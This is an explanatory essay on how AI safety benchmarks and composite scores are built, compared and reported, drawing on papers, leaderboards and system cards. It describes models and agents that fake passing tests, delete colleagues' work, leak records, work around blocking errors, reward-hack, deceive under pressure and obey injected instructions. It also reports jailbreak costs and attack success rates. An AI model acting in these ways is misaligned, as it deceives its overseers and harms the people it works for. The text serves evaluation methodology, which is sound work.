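If two benchmarks measure the same quality, they should rank models in a similar order. Wang and colleagues ran R-Judge and three other benchmarks, using the official code, on up to 22 models from nine developers. InjecAgent tests whether an agent obeys malicious instructions planted in the material its tools return. AgentHarm tests whether it carries out harmful tasks that take several steps. The fourth, AgentDojo, also tests resistance to planted instructions, but only five models completed it. Eighteen models completed the other three, and the rankings have little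 in common. Here are four of the 18, with higher scores safer and ranks in brackets:

| Model | R-Judge (specificity) | InjecAgent | AgentHarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 (18th) | 0.32 (17th) | 0.89 (1st) |
| o3-mini | 0.97 (1st) | 0.87 (6th) | 0.77 (4th) |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.79 (6th) | 0.94 (1st) | 0.42 (13th) |
| Mistral-Large | 0.50 (14th) | 0.81 (9th) | 0.24 (18th) |

A company that chose its agent by AgentHarm alone would pick Llama-3.1-8B, which ranks last or second to last on each of the other two measures.

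Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) had already found much the same in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, which compared how four benchmarks ranked 12 models. Kendall's W, which is 0 when there is no agreement and 1 when all the rankings are identical, was 0.10. Random rankings would agree at least that well 94% of the time.

The results rule out using any one of these scores as a measure of "agent safety" in general. The disagreement doesn't prove that any of the benchmarks is bad. Spotting danger in a log, ignoring planted instructions and declining a harmful task are different behaviours, and Wang and colleagues expected the rankings to differ.

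Testing only a few models can also produce a misleading correlation. Across 18 models, the audit found a correlation of +0.02 between R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm. With only seven models, it was −0.64, which looked like a trade-off between recognising harmless behaviour and refusing harmful tasks. When Wang and colleagues drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter of the sets gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

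Statistical theory predicts about this much noise. When two rankings are unrelated, their correlation typically differs from zero by 1/√(n − 1) by chance, where n is the number of models. That is 0.41 for seven models and 0.24 for 18. It takes about 100 models to bring it down to 0.1.

Testers should therefore state beforehand which other tests should agree with theirs and which should not. In the audit, Wang and colleagues examined one expected agreement by comparing each benchmark with a separate jailbreak test, which sent models 50 forbidden requests with each of three published jailbreak templates. To remove the influence of knowledge, they used each model's capability rank to predict its ranks on the two safety tests and correlated the errors in those predictions. AgentHarm and the jailbreak test correlated at +0.72 across 19 models. The correlations for InjecAgent and R-Judge specificity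 were +0.21 and −0.11, neither clearly different from zero.

AgentHarm and the jailbreak test both measure whether a model helps with harmful requests, so their scores should correlate. The correlation was +0.72, which supports using AgentHarm as a measure of that behaviour. AgentHarm's correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks was only +0.13, so the results don't support using it as a broader measure of safety.

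Even the +0.72 is uncertain, with an interval from +0.17 to +0.97 when the calculation allows for similarities between models from the same developer. Two models had no usable AgentHarm result, and if both had scored 0.90, the interval would include zero. Each model ran only once per benchmark, and the models with benchmark results all date from 2024–25, several generations ago. Wang and colleagues also planned later stages after seeing earlier results, and they call all their analyses exploratory. The F1 problem is more certain because it follows from arithmetic.

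*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) ran eight safety benchmarks, mostly of chat rather than agents, and used 134 models to study how the results relate. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both test whether models refuse harmful requests, correlated at 0.89. Both correlated negatively, between −0.67 and −0.77, with OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful. A single underlying quantity explained 47% of the variation between models, and three explained 77%.

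Fonseca Rivera and colleagues call the three groups of benchmarks refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, but warn that these names only summarise which benchmarks go together. Do-Not-Answer consists of requests that a model should refuse, yet it fell in the same group as TruthfulQA instead of HarmBench. The "contextual harm" pair, AdvBench and Health-ORSC, are the only two of the eight benchmarks that grade responses by matching strings of text. They may agree partly because they share this grading method, so it is worth checking whether tests that use different graders also agree.

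A developer that reports both HarmBench and SORRY-Bench provides little more evidence than one that reports either alone, because a model's result on one largely predicts its result on the other.

### Inability counted as safety

Llama-3.1-8B's first place on AgentHarm may have little to do with caution. AgentHarm awards points for each part of a harmful task that an agent completes, and the safety score in the audit is 1 minus the average share of points earned. An agent therefore scores 1 if it refuses, or if it agrees but can't use the tools. Yu and colleagues observe that GPT-5 may look worse than GPT-2 on this kind of measure because it can do harm that GPT-2 cannot.

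There are signs that Llama-3.1-8B struggled with tools. On InjecAgent it produced a valid output in only 116 of 300 cases, whereas o3-mini did so in all 300. Its score for resisting planted instructions depends almost entirely on what the testers do with the other 184:

| Treatment of invalid outputs | Llama-3.1-8B | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Count as successful attacks | 12.3% | 87.3% |
| Leave out | 31.9% | 87.3% |
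| Count as safe | 73.7% | 87.3% |

If invalid outputs counted as safe, Llama-3.1-8B would score higher than Gemini 2.5 Flash because it failed to produce usable answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a valid output in 297 cases and would score 71.3%.

Inability doesn't fully explain the AgentHarm results. Wang and colleagues had another model judge how often each agent refused, and this refusal rate correlated with the AgentHarm score at 0.69. When they used the refusal rate instead of the score, the correlation with the jailbreak test fell only from +0.72 to +0.67. So across the whole set of models, AgentHarm seems to largely reflect willingness, though it could still be badly wrong for a single weak model.

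Many agent benchmarks make it hard to tell whether an agent is safe or just unable to do harm. Li and colleagues catalogued 40 agent benchmarks and found that 26 give the agent only a narrow set of tools, so an agent may behave well because it has no means of misbehaving. Twenty-four report safety without measuring whether the agent could do useful work.

A grader can also make the opposite mistake and count inability as danger. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, trained small models further on tasks such as multiple-choice science questions, then sent them 1,840 harmful prompts. Some models kept to the multiple-choice format and answered with a single letter. Llama Guard, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, marked many of these answers as unsafe. Someone who saw only the scores would have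 concluded that the extra training made the models more dangerous, when it had made them incoherent.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that Llama Guard's verdicts didn't match those of a grader that looks for refusals, even for models that still wrote normal sentences. A model can respond to a harmful request with a safe explanation instead of refusing.

Counting attempts separately from completed harm helps to distinguish inability from restraint, and so does giving the agent harmless tasks that need the same skills. Suppose two agents each receive 100 requests for malware and 100 requests for harmless programs of similar difficulty (the figures are invented):

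| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Refused to write malware | 30 | 95 |
| Tried and failed | 65 | 0 |
| Wrote working malware | 5 | 5 |
| Completed the harmless programs | 8 | 80 |

Both agents produce malware for 5% of requests, and a buyer who will never change the model or its tools could treat them as equally safe on this measure. But agent A attempted 70 of the 100 requests and usually failed because it lacked skill, which also makes it useless for harmless work. If an upgrade raised its success rate on such programs to 80% without changing its willingness, it would write working malware for about 56 of the 100 requests.

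## Setting the three scores side by side, and when to combine them

Suppose testers have measured three invented systems and put every score on a scale from 0 to 100, where higher is better:

| System | Performance | Generalisation | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 50 | 40 |
| B | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| C | 95 | 80 | 5 |

No system in the table beats another on all three scores, so all three systems are on the Pareto front and the table doesn't show which is best. C leads on performance and generalisation but is far behind on safety. A does better than B on performance but worse on generalisation and safety. Anyone who wants a ranking has to decide how much of one score to give up for more of another. Stanford HAI notes that gains in safety can reduce accuracy and that no framework exists for managing such trade-offs.

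### How the rule decides the winner

A composite index combines several scores into one number by a stated rule. The usual rule is a weighted average: multiply each score by a weight, with weights that sum to 1, and add the results. The geometric mean of three scores is the cube root of their product. In this table the weights apply to performance, generalisation and safety, in that order:

| Rule | A | B | C | Winner |
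|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 60 | 70 | 60 | B |
| Weights of 0.7, 0.15 and 0.15 | 76.5 | 70 | 79.3 | C |
| Weights of 0.75, 0.05 and 0.2 | 78 | 70 | 76.3 | A |
| Geometric mean | 56 | 70 | 34 | B |
| Lowest of the three scores | 40 | 70 | 5 | B |

Each system ranks first under at least one rule. A vendor who chose the weights after seeing the scores could put any of the three first without making an arithmetic error.

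A weighted average fixes how many points of one score make up for a lost point of another. With equal weights, one extra point of performance makes up for one lost point of safety. With weights of 0.7, 0.15 and 0.15, it makes up for 4.7 lost points (0.7 divided by 0.15). C has 65 fewer points of safety than B, which lowers its composite by only 9.75 points. Its 25 extra points of performance add 17.5, and its 10 extra points of generalisation add 1.5. C's composite is therefore more than nine points higher than B's, even though its safety score is close to the bottom of the scale.

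The geometric mean works on ratios instead. Doubling any one score multiplies the composite by 1.26, so raising C's safety from 5 to 10 helps as much as raising its performance from 47.5 to 95 would. A system with a safety score of 5 can't get a composite above 37, even with 100 on the other two scores. But the geometric mean penalises mediocre safety much less than terrible safety. A system with scores of 100, 100 and 35 would get 70.5 and narrowly beat B.

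Using the lowest of the three scores as the combined score prevents a high score from making up for a low one. But it ignores the other two scores, so a system with 100, 100 and 70 would only tie with B, although it is better on two scores and equal on the third.

### What a point of safety is worth

The conversion to a 100-point scale can matter more than the weights, which get most of the attention. Suppose one system leaks customers' records in 1% of runs and another in 0.1%. If the safety score is 100 minus the percentage of runs that leak, they score 99.0 and 99.9. With equal weights, this tenfold difference in leaks moves the composite by only 0.3 points, which a slightly better performance score would cancel.

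Testers could use a logarithmic scale instead:

safety score = −25 × log₁₀(failure rate)

A rate of 1% then scores 50, and 0.1% scores 75. The same two systems now differ by 8.3 points in the composite. Neither conversion is wrong, but a reader who sees only "safety: 15% of the total" can't tell which one the testers used, or how much a leak affects the composite.

A composite also has its own uncertainty. If the errors in the three scores are independent, then:

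composite interval = √( Σ (weight × interval of that score)² )

Suppose every system's scores have intervals of ±6 points for performance, ±14 for generalisation and ±10 for safety. With weights of 0.7, 0.15 and 0.15, the composite has an interval of about ±5 points, and the difference between two systems' composites has an interval of about ±7. C's lead of 2.8 points over A could therefore easily be luck. Its 35-point deficit on safety is too large to be luck, but the composite doesn't show that this result is more certain than C's overall lead.

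### When a composite makes sense

A composite is easiest to defend when the scores share a real unit and the person who sets the weights also bears the consequences. The company buying the coding agent could use money as the unit. Suppose each bug fixed saves $300. Of 1,000 bugs, the agent fixes about 675, which saves $202,500. On the other 325, its faked tests, deletions and leaks cost an estimated $426 per run, or about $138,000. Assuming it does no harm on the bugs it fixes, and ignoring its small running costs, the company gains about $64,000.

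This figure is more useful than a score out of 100, because it is what the buyer wants to know. It also shows how uncertain the outcome is. The estimated cost of leaks ranges from about $50 to $1,400 per run, so the company could gain about $178,000 or lose about $261,000. Measuring the leak rate over more runs would probably help this buyer more than any refinement of the performance score.

Readers of a public report weigh risks differently. A hobbyist with a disposable test project would worry much less about a leak than a bank with live accounts, so a composite score meant for both would suit neither. If a publisher wants one anyway, perhaps to shorten a list of 200 systems, it should show the three scores beside the composite and let readers change the weights.

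### A bar, a plot or the bare table

A minimum safety bar removes systems that are too dangerous before anyone compares the rest. A bar at 50 leaves only B, while a bar at 30 leaves both A and B, and a buyer who cares most about performance then takes A. High performance cannot make up for a safety score below the bar, and systems that pass get no credit for extra safety. This method suits harms that no benefit could justify, such as help with a biological weapon, but the result depends heavily on where the bar is set. The report must also state whether the measured score or the lower end of its interval has to clear the bar. If B's safety is 70 with an interval of 60 to 80, B passes a bar of 65 by the measured score but not by the lower end.

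FAR.AI, a research organisation, set a minimum standard by listing required defences rather than a score. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, it attacked the safeguards of four leading models under identical conditions. It found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol at an estimated cost below $14,000, but broke the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each. The accompanying "Minimal Standard for Safeguards" consists entirely of defences that rival developers already use, so it is achievable. It may still be too low, because even the best current practice may be too weak for some harms.

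SkillAudit, the tester of add-on packages for agents, shows how much depends on the scoring beneath a bar. Its safety score starts at 100 and loses points for each risk it finds, as *From Fixed-Suite Benchmarking to Skill-Centered Assessment* (2026) explains:

safety score = 100 − Σ (severity penalty × confidence that the risk exists × confidence that an agent triggers it)

The penalty is 15 points for a high-severity risk, 10 for a medium one and 5 for a low one, and the score never falls below 10. A package is rated "Risky" if it scores below 80. One high-severity risk, even with full confidence on both counts, leaves a score of 85, so the package is rated "Caution" and would need at least one more risk to be rated "Risky". A developer who would reject a package for one confirmed password theft needs a different rule, such as "no confirmed high-severity risk".

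Of the 226 packages in the main test, 17 scored below 80. With a threshold of 86, 22 would have failed, and with a required score of 100, 98 would have failed. The result also depends on which agent runs the package. Runtime tests confirmed 23% of the suspected risks when Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran the packages in Claude Code and 53% when GPT-5.4 ran them in Codex, so the same package could pass with one agent and fail with another. The correlation between utility and safety was only 0.111, which is a good reason not to use one as a substitute for the other.

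A plot of the trade-off keeps more information than a bar. With performance on one axis and safety on the other, B, A and C form a curve that falls more and more steeply. Moving from B to A gains 20 points of performance but loses 30 of safety, which some buyers might accept. Moving from A to C gains only 5 points and loses 35. The plot also shows which systems nobody should buy. If a fourth system scored 65, 60 and 60, B would beat it on all three scores, and a buyer could rule it out without choosing any weights. The plot leaves out generalisation, where C is strong, so a report would need a second plot or a label beside each point.

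Real systems sometimes look like C. F5 Labs' *Capability Is Closing the Open Closed Gap Security Is Not* gives capability and security figures from the company's August leaderboard. Grok 4.5 had the highest capability score of any xAI model, at 53.8%, but the lowest security score of any model on the leaderboard, at 45.2. Its predecessor, Grok 4.3, scored 70.28 on security. F5 sells security products, so it has an interest in alarming results, but a plot of its figures would at least show customers that the upgrade came with a large drop in the security score.

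For three systems, a plain table is hard to improve on. Anybody can read its nine numbers in a few seconds, and it doesn't impose a fixed trade-off between the scores. With 50 systems, the table becomes tiring to read, and a plot or a minimum score helps to shorten the list.

### Separate indexes for capability and risk

The AI Dashboard, which the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* announced in late 2025, has separate leaderboards for text, vision and risk. The text and vision indexes each cover five benchmarks. The Risk Index averages six tests on a scale from 0 to 100, where lower is safer:

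| Test | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test, refusal set | How useful the model is for answering biology questions that could serve good or bad ends |
| Agent Red Teaming | How well the model resists jailbreaks |
| Humanity's Last Exam, miscalibration | Overconfidence on difficult academic questions |
| MASK | How easily pressure makes the model give deliberately false answers |
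| Machiavelli | Strategic deception in text-based scenarios |
| TextQuests Harm | Intentionally harmful actions in text adventure games |

At the launch, Gemini 3 Pro came first on both capability indexes but only ninth on risk. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged second place on the capability indexes and had the best Risk Index, 33.6. Both models are now several releases old, so these figures shouldn't guide purchases today, but they show why separate scores are useful. An overall average would have hidden Gemini's ninth place behind its two first places. The Center for AI Safety also runs the tests itself, so every model gets the same ones. This provides much of what fargento wanted companies to print in "The missing column".

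Within the Risk Index, though, good results on some of the six tests can offset bad results on others. A model that scored 0 on four tests and 100 on the other two would average 33.3, slightly better than Opus 4.5. If the two failures were help with virology and weakness against jailbreaks, the model would be dangerous despite its excellent average. The index also gives overconfidence about exam questions the same weight as help with virology. Users of the index should therefore look at the six results behind it. There is also no generalisation score, since the tests of abstract reasoning go into the text index along with coding.

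Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform takes a different approach. It covers models from 15 developers and gives each a capability score and a safety score in four domains: cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. Its Risk Index for a domain reflects both, so dangerous skill counts against a model and strong safeguards count in its favour. A simple rule of this kind (an illustration, not the platform's own formula) would be:

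risk = capability × (1 − safety / 100)

A model with a capability of 80 and a safety score of 75 then has a risk of 20, as does one with a capability of 25 and a safety score of 20. The two may be about equally risky for a customer using the finished products. But if the safeguards were removed, for example after someone stole the weights, the first model's risk would rise to 80 and the second's only to 25, so the index can't replace its two parts.

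The component scores also show why a risk index changes. In the platform's report for the third quarter of 2025, the highest Risk Index had risen over a year by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control. Models that reason at length before they answer had much higher capability scores than other models but roughly the same safety scores. Under the illustrative rule, a rise in capability from 50 to 75 increases the risk by half even if the safeguards don't change. A developer who saw only the index might wrongly conclude that its safeguards had weakened.

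### The same measure twice

In *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, Pal (2026) sent 12 models 400 harmful requests each, first plainly and then wrapped in published jailbreak prompts. An appendix offers a composite score "for readers who want one number". It is the geometric mean of four sub-scores: the success rate of the wrapped requests; the share of replies that are confused, neither refusing nor complying; the rise in success rate from plain to wrapped requests; and the difference in success rate between cybercrime topics and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics.

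For each measure, the most successful of the 12 models gets 100 and the least successful gets 0:

sub-score = 100 × (worst value − this model's value) / (worst value − best value)

| Model | Wrapped requests that succeeded | Confused replies | Rise from plain to wrapped | Difference between topics | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.4% | 0.6% | 7.6 points | 1.1 points | 100 |
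| Llama 3.1 70B | 17.4% | 2.1% | 14.0 points | 11.2 points | 84 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 25.4% | 9.2% | 20.6 points | 3.1 points | 78 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 70.8% | 31.1% | 59.0 points | 33.9 points | 0 |

Gemini scores 100 because it was the best of these 12 models on every measure, even though nearly one in ten wrapped requests succeeded against it. The choice of models can also push a composite down to 0. Mixtral 8x7B has a composite of about 58, and wrapped requests succeeded against it 41% of the time, the highest rate among the six larger models. If Pal had compared only those six, Mixtral would have scored 0 on that measure. Its composite would then have dropped to 0 with no change in its behaviour, because a geometric mean is zero if any of its components is zero.

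Pal warns that the composite "counts ASR twice", where ASR is the attack success rate. Few plain requests succeed, so the rise in success rate from plain to wrapped requests nearly equals the rate for wrapped requests, and the two correlate at 0.996 across the models. The four measures nominally have equal influence, but these two are almost the same measure, so attack success has half the total influence. Without the rise, Llama's lead over Phi would shrink from about 6 points to about 4. The distortion is modest here because most of the measures agree, but it could decide the ranking of models with close scores.

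The difference between topics is a stranger component, because a model can score well on it by being equally unsafe on both. Phi complied with 30.4% of the wrapped cybercrime requests and 27.3% of those on chemical, biological and similar topics. Llama complied with 21.4% and 10.2%, respectively. Llama was safer on both topics but scores about 69 on this measure, while Phi scores about 94.

Pal reasonably describes the composite as a way to show each model's profile rather than as a calibrated metric. Anyone building a composite to inform a decision should calculate the correlations between its component scores before setting weights. They should also fix the ends of each scale in advance, for example at 0% and 100% success, so that a model's score doesn't depend on the other models being compared.

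### Numbers that nobody measured

A composite score needs a value in every cell, which tempts evaluators to fill gaps with guesses. In *EvalSafetyGap*, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) assembled public evidence on ten models and seven indicators: capability, resistance to one attack attempt, resistance to 100 attempts, resistance to flattering the user, privacy, transparency and openness to audit. They marked 13 of the 70 values as estimates. A separate table of evidence sources labels 27 cells "estimated", including eight of the ten for resistance to 100 attempts. They explain that the two labels mean different things, but a reader would struggle to tell how many of the values anyone had measured.

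Their safety composite works out as the plain average of the six indicators other than capability. For Grok 4, all four indicators of behaviour are among the 13 estimates, and the composite is 0.475 on a scale from 0 to 1. If those four values were treated as unknown, the composite could be anything from 0.11 to 0.78. The top of that range is just above the score for Claude Opus 4.5, the highest of the ten. It would have been more honest to leave Grok 4's composite blank and give the range beside it than to report a score to three decimal places.

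A single wrong estimate could also change the order of Mistral Large 3, which has a composite of 0.547, and Kimi K2, which has 0.502. The evidence table labels both models' scores for resistance to 100 attempts as estimated. An error of 0.3 in either score would move that model's composite by 0.05, which is more than the gap between the two.

The composite also depends on which measures it includes. Claude Opus 4.5 leads Llama 4 by 0.165 on the composite, but by only 0.08 without transparency and openness to audit. About half of the lead therefore comes from how well Anthropic documented its model, which helps regulators but doesn't prevent jailbreaks. On resistance to 100 attempts alone, Llama 4 comes first with 0.52, while Claude scores 0.37. Ulurmak and Kurban don't treat their table as a ranking, and their numbers support their advice to report capability, behaviour under attack and disclosure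 separately.

### Credit only when no rule is broken

Scores for agents can be combined in a different way, because a single run can show both whether the agent finished the task and whether it did harm on the way. ST-WebAgentBench, a benchmark for agents that operate websites, uses a joint measure called completion under policy. The agent gets credit for a task only if it completes the task and breaks none of the rules that apply to it. METR follows the same logic in its standard practice of counting cheating runs as failures.

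The joint figure requires results from each run. If an agent completes 70% of its tasks and breaks a rule in 20%, it may have completed anywhere from 50% to 70% without a breach. These three invented agents each attempted 100 tasks:

| Agent | Completed | Broke a rule | Completed without breaking a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 70 | 20, all in tasks it completed | 50 |
| Y | 70 | 20, all in tasks it failed | 70 |
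| Z | 50 | 0 | 50 |

Agents X and Y have the same completion and breach rates but differ by 20 points on the joint measure. X may be committing breaches to finish tasks, which would make its completion rate misleading. Y commits its breaches when it gets stuck.

An agent that does nothing scores zero on this measure, so unlike a plain safety score, it doesn't reward inaction. But a breach counts as no worse than a failure. X and Z tie at 50, although X broke a rule 20 times and Z never did. Y would score highest even if it had deleted a database in each of the 20 tasks it failed. The measure also gives a skipped confirmation box the same weight as a leak of customers' records. It is a better performance score than plain completion, but it can't replace a safety score.

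Work on safe reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error while limiting the harm it does, had already met the same difficulty. Researchers there reported the reward an agent earned and the number of violations separately. A common way to state the goal is:

maximise reward R, subject to violations V ≤ d

Here d is the maximum number of violations the designers will tolerate, so it sets a minimum safety bar. The alternative is to maximise a weighted composite, R − λV, where λ is the weight given to each violation. Suppose one agent earns a reward of 30 with 10 violations, and another earns 15 with 2. The first agent scores higher when λ is 1 (20 against 13), but the second scores higher when λ is 2 (11 against 10). A limit of five violations rules out the first agent whatever its reward. Reporting reward and violations separately lets readers apply their own weight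 or limit.

The coding agent's 67.5% already excludes the runs with edited tests. Suppose the engineers reread the logs of the 135 fixes and find three in which the agent deleted a colleague's unfinished work. That leaves 132 bugs, or 66%, that the agent fixed without breaking a rule.

### A specimen report

The report below sets out the coding agent's invented results side by side. It gives no composite score because the engineers are writing for several teams that do different work. A team whose projects all use the company's private language should look first at the 20% result, and a team that handles customers' records should look first at the leaks.

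| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Coding agent, exact model version and date; file editor and test runner but no internet; at most 10 test runs and $5 per bug; standard filters on |
| Intended use | Fixing bugs in the company's private projects, unsupervised, with no access to live databases |
| Performance score | 67.5% of old bugs fixed in one attempt (135 of 200; 95% interval 61% to 74%), at $2.96 per fix |
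| Fixed without breaking a rule | 66% (132 of 200; 59% to 73%); rules against edited tests, deleted work and leaked records |
| Generalisation score: efficiency | 20% on bugs in an unseen language after one manual and three examples (10 of 50), against 58% on familiar tasks (29 of 50); gap of 38 points (20 to 56); 44% after 30 examples |
| Generalisation score: breadth | Fixing bugs 67.5%; adding small features 48%; moving data between databases 12% |
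| Safety score | Harmful conduct in 4.4% of runs on bugs that the agent cannot fix (22 of 500; 2.8% to 6.6%); lower is safer |
| Safety by type of harm | Faked tests 3.0% (1.7% to 4.9%); deleted work 1.0% (0.3% to 2.3%); leaked records 0.4% (0.05% to 1.4%) |
| Check against real use | Faked tests in 6% of 400 real runs on bugs that it could not fix (about 4% to 9%), so the 3.0% is probably too low |
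| Grading | Engineers read all 500 logs; no unusable runs |
| Signs that the agent recognised a test | Mentioned in 40 of 500 runs; it faked tests in 1 of those and 14 of the rest; unspoken recognition unknown |
| Possible contamination | The 200 old bugs are public, so the performance score may include memorised fixes |
| Who ran the tests | The buyer's own engineers; the vendor had no say over the text |
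| Not tested | Requests for malware; jailbreaks; malicious instructions hidden in project files; the model without its filters; access to live databases; tasks that last more than a day |

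## What developers, conferences and laws ask for now

A buyer who wants the information in the specimen for a leading model has to combine the launch page, which the developer writes for customers, with the system card, a much longer report on the model's safety tests.

### What a launch page compares

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for its September 2026 flagship, ends with 40 rows of results. Sorted into the three scores, they divide as follows:

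| Score | Rows | Rows with a figure for another company's model |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | 31 | 23 |
| Generalisation (the three ARC-AGI benchmarks) | 3 | 3 |
| Safety (OpenAI's "Alignment" table) | 6 | 1 |

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish some performance comparisons in which a competitor's model scores higher. OpenAI's table puts Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 ahead of its own Astra, by 65.7 to 61.2, on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of capability tests. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Anthropic's table for Claude Fable 5.2 shows Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ahead on one office automation benchmark.

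The only safety comparison comes from an internal test in which models operate a computer on tasks that OpenAI selected to provoke misbehaviour. Astra caused unintended harm in 2.4% of cases, against 9.5% for Claude Fable 5.1, 11.5% for Claude Opus 5 and 22.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is close to the column that fargento wanted. OpenAI also ran the models in a generic harness, without the extra protections that its own customers get. But OpenAI wrote the test, and Astra's rate is about a quarter of the next lowest, so somebody else needs to confirm the result. The row also has no figure for any Gemini model.

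Another safety result appears only as a dash. OpenAI left Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 out of three life-science tests because, according to a footnote, the models refused most of the questions. A drug company would probably care more about these refusals than about Astra's 60.3% on one of the tests.

Readers also need the footnotes to interpret the generalisation rows. OpenAI lists Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, achieved with custom memory settings, beside scores for Claude Opus 5 and Sol that match their results in the official harness. A footnote mentions the settings, but the page omits Astra's score of 62.7% in the official harness.

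The closest match to the specimen's gap between familiar and unseen tasks is in the cybersecurity table. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that models might have learned about old flaws in training, so it built a second version from flaws of the previous three months:

| Model | ExploitBench | Version with recent flaws |
|---|---|---|
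| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 39.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 5.5% |

Memorisation does not explain all of Astra's 61-point gap. The new version of the test has only 20 flaws, some of which may be impossible to exploit under its rules, and OpenAI says that Sol would have scored 11.5% with looser limits on run length. Still, a reader who saw only the 100% score would badly overestimate how well Astra does on flaws that are new to it.

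### What only the system card shows

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is much closer to the specimen on safety. OpenAI breaks some results down by type of harm and gives them with and without a safeguard. One set comes from simulated office work with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. The safeguard is a confirmation policy, which tells the model when to stop and ask the user:

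| Unintended outcome | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 3.4% | 3.0% | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 6.8% | 4.3% | 38.0% | 7.4% |
| Data sent where it should not go | 4.3% | 4.5% | 14.1% | 8.8% |
| Unauthorised message to outsiders | 1.7% | 1.4% | 12.9% | 8.4% |

(A single harm can have a higher rate than the total, presumably because it was possible in only some of the tasks.)

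Sol's overall rate is 5.5 times Astra's without the policy and 2.7 times Astra's with it. Users get the policy by default, so a company that replaces Sol with Astra should expect the smaller improvement.

The card also contains a less flattering result that OpenAI left off the launch page. When an error message or a content rule blocked Astra, it looked for a way round in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for Sol. Hsu and Arnesen found that models behave worse in this kind of test than in real use, so the rate in everyday work may well be lower than 19%. But the launch page shows two zeros from related tests, and a customer who read only those would think that Astra always respects such barriers.

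In the card, OpenAI compares Astra with its own earlier models on jailbreaks, deception and office work. Such comparisons can make a new model look better than it is if the test items were chosen because older models failed them. Suppose an old model and a new one each fail on 5% of all requests, and their failures are unrelated. If testers collect 100 requests that the old model failed, it fails all 100 again and the new model fails about five. The new model looks 20 times safer, although the two are equally safe. OpenAI acknowledges that it designed its fixed set of jailbreak prompts to defeat earlier models, and that those models' low scores are therefore expected. Half of the prompts came from an attacking program that OpenAI hadn't used in training. They test whether Astra's training carries over to new attacks, but they don't remove the bias against the older models.

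Anthropic relies more on overall judgements. In its card for Claude Opus 5.5, it treats the model as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons but not with novel ones, and rates the risk of catastrophe from misalignment as "low". The only models it names for comparison in the summary are other Claude models. Google DeepMind summarises its safety results in model cards and puts the full results in separate safety reports, so a customer comparing Gemini with its rivals has to find both documents.

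Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index found that nearly all leading developers report results on capability benchmarks, but their reporting on benchmarks for safety and other aspects of responsible AI is patchy.

### Grades for companies, scores for models

Outside groups have tried to supply the missing comparisons. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, grades nine companies from A to F. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

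These grades rate companies, not models. Four of the 37 indicators are groups of benchmark results. The others include whether a company protects whistleblowers, whether it has signed voluntary commitments and how it handles military work. Seven experts graded each company in six areas, chose their own weights and kept their individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot recalculate the result with different weights.

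The choice of areas also affects the ranking. The Chinese developers Z.ai and Alibaba got C- for current harms, the area that contains the benchmarks, and Meta got D-. Meta still ranked above both overall, partly because the panel failed Z.ai and Alibaba on risk assessment.

A company's habits may matter most to an investor or a regulator. But Anthropic's C+ applies to its whole range, so it doesn't help a buyer choose between two Claude models. The institute also stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, before GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5 came out.

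Gray Swan, a start-up that tests the security of AI systems, compares individual models on 17 indicators in its Frontier Hazard Tracker. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, a summary of a TechCrunch report, gives some of the results, including those for reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. GPT-6.2 Astra did this 0.8% of the time across 25 scenarios, compared with 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

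Google did far better on prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. Gemini 4 Argon had the best published result, while a different Google model had the worst on the other harm. The chance that at least one of 15 prompt injection attacks would succeed was 2.3% for Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% for an Nvidia model, which had the highest.

Gray Swan pays for its public assessments and controls their conclusions. It has also worked with OpenAI to test Astra and with Nvidia to develop new safety tests, so readers of either company's results should know about those relationships.

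### Rules for reporting a safety test

Better comparisons depend on better descriptions of each test. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, offer developers a checklist for reporting benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities. They consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. The checklist has six headings:

| Heading | Examples of what a report should state |
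|---|---|
| Threat relevance | What result would show that the model has, or lacks, the dangerous capability |
| Test construction and grading | The number of questions; whether anyone checked the automatic grader against people |
| Elicitation | The exact model version; which safeguards were on |
| Model performance | The number of runs; the uncertainty |
| Baseline | Who the human comparison group were, and how their test differed |
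| Interpretation | What would prove the conclusion wrong; how long staff had to study the results before release |

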